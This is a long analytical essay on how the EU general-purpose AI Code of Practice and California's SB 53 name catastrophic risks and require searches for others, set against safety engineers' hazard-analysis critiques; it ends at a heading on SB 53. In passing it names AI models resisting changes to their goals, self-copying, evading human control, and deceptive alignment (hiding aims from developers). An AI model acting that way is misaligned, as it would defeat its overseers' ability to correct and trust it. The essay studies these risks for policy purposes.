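# Named catastrophic risks and open-ended risk identification in the EU AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53

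## Hazards, threat models and the safety engineers' objection

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), both from 2025, name a few catastrophic risks that developers of the most advanced AI models must address. The Code also requires signatories to look for other risks on that scale, but it is unclear on a first reading whether SB 53 requires any wider search. Safety engineers, whose field developed around aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, object that AI companies pick the dangers they test for instead of deriving them from a systematic study of the whole system.

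Whether the two sets of rules answer that objection is partly a legal question, but the objection itself comes from engineering. AI companies have borrowed some of the engineers' terms and changed their meanings, so it helps to start with definitions.

### Terms

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its basic definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In a chemical plant, a tank of chlorine under pressure is a hazard and a burst valve is a hazardous event. The risk depends on how often valves burst and how many people live downwind.

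Other engineers define "hazard" slightly differently. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe it as a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding ways that control over a process can become unsafe, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. On all of these definitions, a hazard exists before anyone gets hurt, so engineers can look for it beforehand.

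People at AI companies talk more often of threat models. A threat model is an account of how an AI model could lead to a particular harm, and companies use it to decide what to test and what to guard against. For example, a person with little training in biology might get detailed help from a chatbot and make a known pathogen. Feakins and colleagues think the term serves roughly the same purpose as "hazardous event". Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, is less comfortable with it. In computer security, threat modelling protects a system from hostile surroundings, whereas safety work aims to stop the system from harming the people and things around it. Anyone who begins by imagining an attacker may overlook the harm a system does while working as its makers intended. AI companies have extended the term to cover a model that evades human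 control on its own initiative, so the worry applies more to the habit of starting with an attacker than to every use of the term.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and regulations passed in 1992 made safety cases compulsory for offshore energy installations. Since 2024, researchers have sketched safety cases for AI models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their frameworks, the standing documents in which developers set out how they assess and limit severe risks. A safety case addresses each identified hazard in turn, so it does not cover hazards that nobody identified.

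In AI policy, a general-purpose model is one that people can use for many different tasks, either directly or after further training. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Systemic risk is the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

### The objection

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, defines the discipline as managing hazards by identifying and evaluating them, then eliminating or controlling them. The definition appears in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report. Identification comes first, so a mistake there carries through every later step.

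*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why engineers put so much weight on the early stages. It divides the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, from describing the environment, through hazard analysis and safety requirements, to a final case for putting the system into service. Late in the sequence, engineers verify that the finished product meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure of verification. They trace all the accidents to an earlier step, at which engineers check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and sometimes to the hazard analysis before it. For example, they say, the designers of the 737 involved in the fatal MCAS crashes had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor feeding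 that automatic flight-control function. Bloomfield and Rushby base their claim on long experience and give no dataset for it. If they are right, an AI company that tests its model very well against a fixed set of dangers is doing well at the stage where aviation has had the least trouble.

Researchers had applied the argument to AI some years before. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, drew seven lessons from Leveson's work and treated safety as an emergent property of technology, people and institutions together, which can't be established by inspecting a single component. A year later, Khlaaf complained that AI researchers were adopting the names of safety techniques without the conditions under which those techniques work. After the AI summits in Britain and South Korea, 16 major developers agreed to publish safety frameworks, which gave the engineers company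 documents to criticise.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, makes the most direct criticism. He reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as of the first half of 2025 and found references to expert workshops and exercises, internal discussions and forecasting. He found no description of a systematic method for identifying hazards, which the international risk management guidelines, ISO 31000, call for. He argues that without such a method, nobody can be confident that a company has missed nothing important, so nobody can have high confidence in its safety case. His evidence is limited to what companies had published, and a company could run a structured analysis without describing it in its framework. His first recommendation is therefore that developers disclose whatever method they use.

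These critics form a fairly small circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. Ibrahim Habli of the University of York co-wrote two of the papers, and Dobbe and Mylius both build on Leveson. Bloomfield, at City St George's in London, and Rushby, at the research institute SRI International in California, reach much the same conclusion from their own work on assurance.

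### Four questions inside the objection

The objection is easier to test when divided into four questions: who chooses the hazards, by what method, within what system boundary, and at what points in the system's life. A company could do well on one of these and badly on the rest.

Manufacturers in regulated industries identify many of the hazards themselves. The engineers who design an aircraft engine also work out how it could hurt someone, because that work requires access to the design, but other people check it. McDermid and colleagues describe scrutiny that generally becomes more independent as the potential for harm rises, with a regulator's approval at the end. A company that identifies its own hazards is therefore following normal aviation practice, provided that someone outside the company can reject its list.

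To Bloomfield and Rushby, the commitments that AI developers made at the Seoul summit appeared to assume the worst case throughout, with hostile surroundings, highly dangerous applications and catastrophic outcomes. They thought this approach was plausible, but found no explanation of why these particular hazards had been chosen. They contrast it with the 2021 survey of foundation models led by Rishi Bommasani, which looked at healthcare, law and education and so found very different hazards, including threats to fairness. Feakins and colleagues report a similar split among those who write about AI safety cases, some of whom count only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, while others include a wider range. They think that any plan for a regulator to evaluate safety cases raises the question of who decides. Dobbe wants the search for hazards to do justice to the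 people most harmed by AI systems, who are seldom in a company's expert workshop.

The clearest contrast with an expert workshop is the chemical industry's hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which engineers work through a design with a fixed set of prompts. For a pipe that feeds a reaction vessel, the team asks what happens if the flow fails to arrive, if it arrives when it shouldn't, if there is too much flow or pressure, and if the pipe carries the wrong substance. They ask which known failures could cause each deviation, then move on to the next pipe. An outsider who reads the record can see which pipe they skipped, but can't tell from a workshop what the experts failed to consider.

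The critics acknowledge that systematic methods have limits too. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that hazard analysis still takes human skill and experience. STPA, the method Mylius favours, starts from a list of losses that stakeholders want to avoid, so someone still has to choose what matters, though they do so earlier and openly. Khlaaf warns against techniques made for hardware, such as failure modes and effects analysis, because they assume that parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of its design. She also criticises attempts to catalogue every known harm of machine learning, since a catalogue does not tell anyone how to find those harms in a particular system or how likely they are, a criticism that is also relevant to regulators who work from a list.

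The hazards a team can identify depend on where it draws the system boundary. If an aircraft engine breaks apart and its casing fails to hold the pieces, a team that has studied only the engine will see that the engine is ruined, but only a team that has studied the whole aircraft will see that the fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. It does not certify software separately, and considers it only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

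AI companies have mostly drawn the boundary around the model. McDermid and colleagues examined an early version of Google DeepMind's framework, which had four risk domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. They conclude that, in engineering terms, these are things a model can do rather than hazards. A model able to acquire resources and run extra copies of itself might use them for pictures of cats or a search for signs of cancer, and nobody can judge the danger without knowing where the model is used. OpenAI's list at the time was of the same kind, covering cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, persuasion and model autonomy. It closely resembles the four risks that the Code names for every signatory. McDermid and colleagues would still class the entries in such lists as "particular risks", the category that includes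 the engine break-up, because the consequences reach far beyond the part that failed.

Bloomfield and Rushby would extend the boundary even further to include the service through which people use a model. The CrowdStrike crash showed that a company can do a great deal of damage by distributing a faulty update to all its customers at once, and an AI company could do the same even if its model behaved well in testing.

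Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing alarming, and argues that it is safe to release. They compare this with aerospace, where an engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and firing birds into it is one step among many. The equivalent decisions in AI would include what to leave out of the training data, whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read, and what to watch for from release until the company retires the model.

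Another reason to keep returning to the analysis is that safety measures create hazards, which a list drawn up once, before those measures exist, cannot include. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who worry about fire in an aircraft's electronics bay and add a system to put it out. The engineers must then consider what happens when that system fails.

### Replies

The critics themselves put the main replies, some of them quite forcefully.

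A general-purpose model has no single operating context. Engineers can analyse a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, but the maker of a language model does not know whether a customer will use it to draft letters or plan a ship's voyages. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this makes the first five of their eight steps hard, including hazard analysis, and they assign those steps to the firms that build applications on the model. Khlaaf calls evaluating the risk of such models "intractable" as long as nobody defines the conditions of use. The same problem arises with far simpler products. A standard for cars lets engineers analyse a component without reference to the vehicle, and one of the York authors advised on an electric motor that might be fitted at every wheel, at the front wheels and the rear axle, or only at the back. Analysing all these arrangements was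 more complex than analysing one actual car.

None of the critics concludes that developers should give up on hazard analysis. Khlaaf proposes that developers write down the conditions under which a system is meant to work, as makers of automated cars do. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through a set of representative applications in detail. Mylius's answer, to analyse a different system, seems best. A company that sells access to its model knows its own service thoroughly. It filters what users type, monitors what the model returns, verifies identities and responds to incidents, and hazards can arise from the way these processes interact. So the reply is a reason not to expect a developer to foresee every use that a customer might find, but the developer should still analyse the service it runs. Where a company lets anyone download the model, there is much less of a service to analyse,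 and the reply is more persuasive.

Concentrating on the worst harms is also defensible. Company frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the company decides in advance what protective measure it will take if a model reaches a certain capability. Although Mylius is interested in systematic coverage, he agrees that when threat modelling has already identified a hazard of particular concern, safety work should go into preventing it before anyone tries to cover everything. Risk calculations also support this focus. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite and would outweigh every other risk. Nuclear engineers also plan for the worst, designing for the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest projectile that could strike the reactor building.

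The nuclear comparison also supports the safety engineers' objection. Each of those worst cases sets an upper limit for a kind of event that engineers have already identified, flooding or impact, and they have to justify that limit. Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be difficult to draw up a set of such cases that covers AI adequately. A severity threshold also sorts only the hazards that somebody has found. Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification, in which a system's goal fails to capture what its designers wanted, becomes a hazardous event only once it could cost billions of dollars, or only once a certain number of deaths is foreseeable. The same flaw may produce a trivial error in one setting and a disaster in another, and small harms can add up when a system repeats them on a vast scale. Putting the worst harms first is a sound way to ration effort, but it requires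 already knowing what they are.

Speed is a more practical difficulty. Engineers do most classical safety analysis by hand, which McDermid and colleagues consider unworkable at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. They call for software tools, and perhaps AI models, to do part of the search for hazards. They also say that adapting HAZOP to such models is still a research problem. A developer asked to follow aviation's example would therefore not yet have a complete method to apply.

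### What the York engineers concede

The two York papers are less critical of the AI laboratories than the objection might suggest. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge significant rigour in the laboratories' testing and call the literature on AI safety cases immensely influential. They think developers are already well placed to keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what engineers have done about it, because developers publish test results and system cards, which describe a model's risks on its release. They also expect some of their own field's tools to be difficult to apply. Formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that software behaves correctly, had well-known difficulties with much more modest programs.

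McDermid and colleagues say traditional engineers could learn from the laboratories, chiefly from how they study closely what a model can do and test it again as it changes. They also note that the laboratories' frameworks go beyond the physical harm that safety engineering has traditionally dealt with, to include political manipulation and cyber attacks. A HAZOP team keeping to that traditional scope might never have identified manipulation as a hazard.

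To show what a proper safety case would look like, Feakins and colleagues (2026) work through two hazardous events, CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developers'. They say these are two of many. Both come from the AI safety literature that they criticise. The worked example shows how to argue about a hazard once it is on the list, but not how a systematic search would have identified it.

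### From companies to rules

None of these papers assesses the Code or SB 53. Most appeared before either text was final, and Feakins and colleagues, who wrote later, deal with safety cases. The engineers criticise how companies choose hazards. Applying their objection to the two instruments changes its target, because a regulator can choose some of the hazards itself.

When a regulator names a risk, it is clear who chose that risk but not whether they used any method. If the regulator tells companies to search for more risks, it leaves the choice of those risks to the companies. The value of that instruction depends on whether the text prescribes a method, how much of the system the search must cover, how often the company must repeat it, and whether anyone outside the company can see the result and reject it.

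## How the EU Code identifies risks

Measure 2.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories both to identify the named risks and to search for others. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign rely on it to meet a legal duty, and the wording of that duty affects what they have to look for.

### Legal standing

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It sets out no method for identifying systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can show that it complies by following the Code or by "alternative adequate means", which it must defend to the Commission.

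The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* provides the official text and records that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the whole Code. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on identifying risks.

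The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe practical advantages of signing the Code. The Commission will focus on whether a signatory adheres to the Code, and it may count the company's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that does not sign has to explain its own measures, perhaps by comparing them with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

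The Code's opening page states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could carry out every step of Measure 2.1 and still be found in breach of Article 55. If the EU adopts harmonised technical standards for these models, a company that meets them will be legally presumed to comply, but the Code creates no such presumption. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines say these enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

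### The four specified risks

Point 2 of Measure 2.1, the simpler half of the provision, requires every signatory to identify four "specified systemic risks" for each model the chapter covers. Appendix 1.4 sets the scope of each risk.

The CBRN risk is that a model enables attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, acquire or use related weapons, or significantly increasing the harm they could do. Cyber offence is defined in the same way, but for large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The appendix lists automated discovery of software vulnerabilities as one way a model could contribute.

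Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The target must be either a large population or people who make high-stakes decisions, so a chatbot that talks one customer into a bad purchase falls outside the definition. Loss of control is the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This might happen if the model resists changes to its goals, copies itself, or creates other AI models autonomously.

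The definitions of CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation risks describe what a model enables someone to do, so the objection that McDermid and colleagues raised against Google DeepMind's early list can also be raised against them. Loss of control is closer to what engineers call a hazard, because it is a dangerous state of a larger system that includes the people who are supposed to be in charge.

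A signatory can't drop any of the four risks at this stage, however confident it is that its model doesn't pose that risk. It has to argue that later, when it analyses the risk.

### The search for other risks

Point 1 describes open-ended identification, the process for finding systemic risks beyond the four that the Code names. The signatory lists possible risks, analyses them, and decides which are systemic.

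To compile the list, a signatory starts from five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These types overlap, and they repeat the wording of the Act's definition of systemic risk. The appendix adds about a dozen examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power. A signatory must therefore consult the examples but need not list them all. The bar for inclusion is low, since a risk qualifies if it could come from the model and could be systemic.

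The signatory must consider information that is not about any particular model, which it might gather from research literature, incident databases, forecasts or interviews. It must also consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It must add any relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. The suggested methods include community consultations and research with vulnerable groups, which partly reflects Dobbe's concern for the people most harmed by AI systems. These methods are optional, so a company could rely on literature reviews and its own experts instead.

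The next step is to analyse the nature and sources of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources. Fourteen are capabilities, such as long-term planning. Ten are propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. The other thirteen concern the model's set-up and surroundings, such as its access to tools, number of users and level of human oversight.

This list of 37 sources is a little like the fixed prompts of a HAZOP study. An engineer could take each source in turn, ask what harm it might cause through this particular model, and record the answer. But Measure 2.1 has the signatory use the sources only to analyse candidate risks it has already compiled, so they don't help it find risks it missed. A company is free to use the sources earlier, and a careful one probably would.

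### What makes a risk systemic

The final step is to decide which candidate risks are systemic under the definition in Article 3(65) of the Act, which sets three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer, through businesses that build products on its model, to the people who use those products.

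Appendix 1.2 restates these conditions as three "essential characteristics". A risk that lacks any of the three does not meet the Act's definition, and the signatory can remove it from the list. The appendix also lists six "contributing characteristics", such as whether a risk can materialise quickly, set off other risks, or cause damage that is hard to reverse. A risk can be systemic without any of these six.

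Many risks from a widely used model could satisfy the conditions on market impact and spread. The condition on high-impact capabilities is much harder to apply. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the test is relative. The European Commission expects the level required to change as capabilities increase.

The word "specific" can be read loosely or strictly, and on the strict reading a risk counts only if it arises from abilities that less advanced models lack. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the chapter favour something close to the strict reading. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called specificity to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition and asked the Commission to state clearly, as an enforcement priority, that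 the obligations apply only to risks of this kind. Their request suggests that the Commission had not already settled the point.

On the looser reading, a risk qualifies if the most advanced models pose it on a large scale, even if weaker models pose a lesser version of it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers that predates the Code, is closer to this reading. It describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at the time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

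The Code gives the looser reading some support. One of its contributing characteristics is that a risk increases with model capabilities or may emerge at the frontier. If every systemic risk had to be found only at the frontier, there would be little reason to list this again as an optional feature. Weaker models can also produce several of the examples in Appendix 1.1, including discrimination and false content. But those examples only help a signatory compile candidate risks, which could still face a strict test afterwards. The strict reading is also closer to the ordinary meaning of "specific".

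However, this means a risk might count as systemic while only the best model poses it, then stop counting once cheaper models pose it too, even though it would then threaten more people.

### An example: emotional reliance on a chatbot

Suppose a signatory is about to release a new model. It will use the model in its own popular chatbot and sell access to other firms, some of which make companion apps. An employee worries that some users will become emotionally dependent on the model, withdraw from other people and suffer serious harm to their mental health.

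The specified risk of harmful manipulation does not obviously cover users becoming dependent on chatbots. Manipulation requires strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, and a user can become dependent on a chatbot that nobody is using to influence anyone. Providers would therefore have to identify dependence as a risk through the Code's open-ended process.

Psychological harm from a chatbot would easily qualify as a candidate risk, because it is a risk to public health and Appendix 1.1 lists "public mental health" as an example. The company would have relevant evidence, such as user complaints, research on earlier chatbots, and any serious incidents involving similar models. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents also cover mental harm, so a signatory could not easily treat psychological injury as outside the chapter's scope.

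The first part of the analysis also supports treating the candidate as a systemic risk. If the chatbot has many millions of users, difficulties among even a small proportion of them could significantly affect public health. The same model would reach more people through the companion apps, so the harm could spread across the value chain. The risk clearly depends on reach, which is a contributing characteristic. Appendix 1.3 lists the ability to persuade, the number of end-users and the vulnerability of the social environment among the possible sources of risk. Under the recitals, which guide the interpretation of the Code, signatories should extrapolate from current adoption rates, so the company should consider how many people may use the chatbot next year as well as how many use it now.

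The company could not easily dismiss the risk by pointing to safeguards in its own app, such as reminders to take a break. In risk assessment, the Code's references to a model generally include versions with few or no safeguards, and the firms making companion apps might not use the same reminders.

The candidate may still fail the requirement that a risk be "specific to high-impact capabilities". A signatory could argue that people can become attached to much simpler chatbots, and that dependence comes more from loneliness and app design than from a frontier model's abilities. On the strict reading, that would be enough to remove the candidate. Someone who wanted to keep it could reply that a more capable model remembers more, speaks more naturally and persuades more effectively, creating a deeper dependence in more people. This reply works on the looser reading, and might work on the strict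 one if the evidence showed a form of dependence that weaker models do not produce.

The result also depends heavily on how a company words the candidate risk. "Emotional reliance on chatbots" sounds like a general problem with the technology, while "prolonged dependence on a model that can sustain a convincing relationship for months" sounds like a problem with advanced models. The Code has no rule about how broadly to describe a risk, so two companies with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions.

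The signatory decides which risks go on its list, and nobody outside the company has to approve the list before the release. The AI Office can send signatories information about emotional reliance, which they must take into account when they compile candidate risks, but they can still remove the risk later. After reading a company's reasons, the Commission could conclude that the company had misread Article 3(65) and failed to assess a systemic risk. If the company challenged that conclusion, the Court of Justice would decide what "specific" means.

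### What follows identification

If the company decides that emotional reliance is a systemic risk, it must treat that risk much as it treats a CBRN risk. The table compares the main duties.

| Duty | The four specified risks | Risks from open-ended identification |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Automatic | Only if the signatory decides that the risk is systemic |
| Risk scenarios | Required | Required |
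| Evaluation, modelling, estimation and monitoring | Required | Required |
| Measurable risk tiers | Required | Required unless tiers are unsuitable, when the signatory sets other criteria |
| Estimate of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Required | Required only if the signatory has set tiers |
| Decision that the risk is acceptable | Required before proceeding | Required before proceeding |

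Under Measure 2.2, the signatory develops scenarios in which each identified risk might materialise. It then gathers more information, tests the model, traces how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. It continues monitoring after release. The signatory may proceed only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable.

Measure 4.1 sets out the formal difference between the four specified risks and other risks. For each specified risk, a signatory must define risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. These tiers are measurable levels, defined mainly by model capability, that help the signatory decide whether a risk is acceptable. For other risks, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

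Letting companies use criteria other than tiers seems reasonable. A company can plausibly set a tier for cyber offence at the point where a model can carry out a certain kind of attack without help. Tiers are harder to define for emotional dependence, which also varies with who uses the model and for how long. But a company that uses tiers must also describe in its framework the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it expects a future model to exceed the highest tier reached so far. The Code does not require this estimate where a company uses other criteria, so the company has less reason to plan for the risk before it grows.

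Measure 3.2 requires Signatories to conduct "open-ended testing" to better understand a risk they have already identified, looking for unexpected behaviour or capabilities. It does not require them to test a model without an identified risk in mind. A team testing a model's cyber skills might still notice that it flatters distressed users, and the company would then have to consider that information the next time it compiled its candidate risks.

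The four named risks thus get special treatment mainly at the identification stage. A risk that the company finds itself is treated almost the same way afterwards, unless the company first decides that it isn't systemic.

### What the company has to record

A signatory describes its work to the AI Office in a Model Report, which is due by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must provide an interim version in the meantime. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe the process the company used to look for risks of the five types, the results, and any information relevant to understanding those results.

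It is less clear whether the Model Report must mention emotional reliance if the company considered it and then removed it. A hazard log would include the entry and the reason for closing it. There is a fair argument that the Model Report should do the same, because readers can't fully understand the results of a selection without knowing what the company rejected, and because the recitals call for an interpretation that serves the purpose of assessing systemic risk.

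The argument against reading Measure 7.3 as requiring rejected candidates in the report is stronger. The "results" of identification are most naturally the risks that the company identified. Measure 7.3 is also very detailed elsewhere, requiring at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, yet it doesn't mention rejected candidates. The drafters could easily have added them if they had wanted them in the report.

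Measure 10.1 partly substitutes for a hazard log. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. A decision to remove a serious candidate risk plausibly qualifies. But signatories need not collect this information in one place until the AI Office asks for it, and the AI Office may not know there is anything to ask about. A hazard log is useful partly because a reviewer can find the closed entries without already suspecting they exist.

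Other outsiders will probably see less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive material. The published version must give the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but the Code does not say it must describe the search for risks.

### Models that are "similarly safe"

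The Code reduces some duties for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Under Appendix 2.2, a signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular systemic risk if three conditions hold. The signatory must not foresee any materially different scenario for that risk. The new model must score no higher than the older reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. The signatory must also know of no other difference between the models that could materially increase the risk.

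A company that meets these conditions can skip independent external evaluation of the new model for that risk, and does not have to give outside evaluators access to it for monitoring after release. It still has to carry out risk identification, because it can compare the scenarios only after doing so.

The choice of reference model is a weak point. A model qualifies if it has been through the Code's full process, but it can also qualify if it was already on the market when the chapter was published in July 2025, even if nobody has searched it for systemic risks in the way Measure 2.1 requires. The company must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. These conditions give some protection against relying on a model with known problems, but less against problems nobody has looked for.

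Companies also compare the two models one risk at a time. A company that has decided emotional reliance isn't a systemic risk doesn't have to compare the models on it. The new model could then be far more likely to create dependence and still count as similarly safe for every risk the company has identified.

### Timing, system boundary and outside review

The Code addresses timing best of the four questions raised by the engineers' objection. A signatory must carry out the full process before placing a model on the market, and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds. Those grounds include new capabilities, access to additional tools, new uses, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. If the signatory's own changes to a model trigger a new assessment, it must finish that assessment before offering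 the changed version to customers.

For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also update the Model Report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will replace it in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe for each identified risk. Between these full assessments, the signatory runs lighter evaluations at points it sets in advance, such as a certain amount of training or a wider release.

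The Code also addresses the engineers' point that safety measures can create hazards. If a company finds a risk unacceptable and adds safeguards, it must then repeat the process, starting with risk identification.

This cycle has gaps at its start and in its later rounds. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities. A company may have chosen the training data by then, and Feakins and colleagues regard that choice as a safety decision. The Code requires the first full assessment only by release, so the search for risks need not inform the model's design. Later rounds may also be less thorough, because a signatory need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, and it could decide that last year's list of candidate risks still is.

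A recital limits the chapter to models, not the wider AI systems in which companies use them. Under the same recital, signatories should still consider the system architecture, other software and computing resources, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. Appendix 1.3 lists poor infrastructure security, weak human oversight and interactions with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk. A company that runs its own chatbot has to monitor the model as part of that service.

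This is broader than the practice that McDermid and colleagues criticised, but narrower than Mylius's proposal to analyse the whole service. Measure 10.1 comes close to that proposal by requiring a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, including how the software components feed into one another. An engineer would want this description at the start of a hazard analysis. Under the Code, however, it is documentation for the AI Office to request, and Measure 2.1 does not require anyone to derive risks from it.

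The Code's drafters chose four hazards for all signatories through a documented process, and each signatory chooses the rest. The AI Office can reject a company's reasoning and has strong powers to act, but it receives the Model Report only around the time of release and, unlike an aviation regulator, does not have to approve the product first. The Code therefore provides outside review, but that review comes later and is less certain than in aviation.

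### Whether "state of the art" requires hazard analysis

Measure 2.1 requires a "structured process" and sets out its steps, but a company could carry out those steps through the expert workshops that Mylius found in company frameworks. The measure does not require companies to work from a description of the system, use a fixed set of prompts to generate candidate risks, or test whether the search is complete.

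A lawyer sympathetic to the engineers might argue that language elsewhere in the chapter supplies the missing requirement that the process for identifying risks be state of the art. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework and must keep it at least at that standard. The framework describes their processes for assessing systemic risk, and the glossary defines assessment to include identification.

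The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risks. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A company therefore can't defend its method simply by showing that its competitors use it too. If safety engineers have a better way to find hazards, their method is arguably part of the state of the art, even if no AI company has adopted it. A recital adds that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

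One argument against applying a state-of-the-art standard to risk identification is that Measure 2.1 doesn't mention one, while three neighbouring provisions do. Measure 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art model evaluations, Measure 3.3 requires state-of-the-art risk modelling, and Measure 3.4 requires state-of-the-art risk estimation, so the drafters probably left the standard out of Measure 2.1 on purpose. The detailed steps in Measure 2.1 also look like a complete account of what a signatory must do to identify risks, and a general duty concerning the framework is an uncertain basis for adding to them.

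Measure 3.3 does not fill the gap either, because its duty to model risks covers only those the company has already identified. A company might well use STPA there, since risk modelling means setting out the pathways by which a risk could materialise. But the company would model emotional reliance only after selecting it in the earlier step.

The argument also depends on a factual claim, that systematic hazard analysis is at the forefront of methods for general-purpose AI and not only for aircraft and chemical plants. But McDermid and colleagues themselves say that adapting HAZOP to such models is still a research problem. A method can be at the forefront of research before it is ready for routine use, but the Commission would find it hard to fine a company for not using a method that isn't ready. Trials of STPA on AI systems, including one that covers reliance on chatbots, provide some evidence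 of how ready that method is.

Under the present text, the argument probably doesn't make any particular method compulsory. A company that followed each step of Measure 2.1 using workshops and literature reviews would have a good defence. But the argument does support asking companies to justify their choice of method. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a justification for choosing a particular best-practice or state-of-the-art process if they rely on that process to comply. The AI Office could ask a company for that justification for its search, and ask why it considered a workshop good enough when other industries use something more systematic.

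## What California's SB 53 lists and what it leaves open

The Code requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, but lets them choose how. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk by a closed list of three kinds of conduct, and most of the duties it places on developers depend on that definition. Developers have considerable freedom in how they assess the listed risks but don't have to search for others, so only the Code combines named risks with open-ended search.

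### Who must comply

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

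Only large developers have to publish a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial archive copy of the Act, the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. In its findings, the Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that it might then need to pass another law.

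### The definition of catastrophic risk

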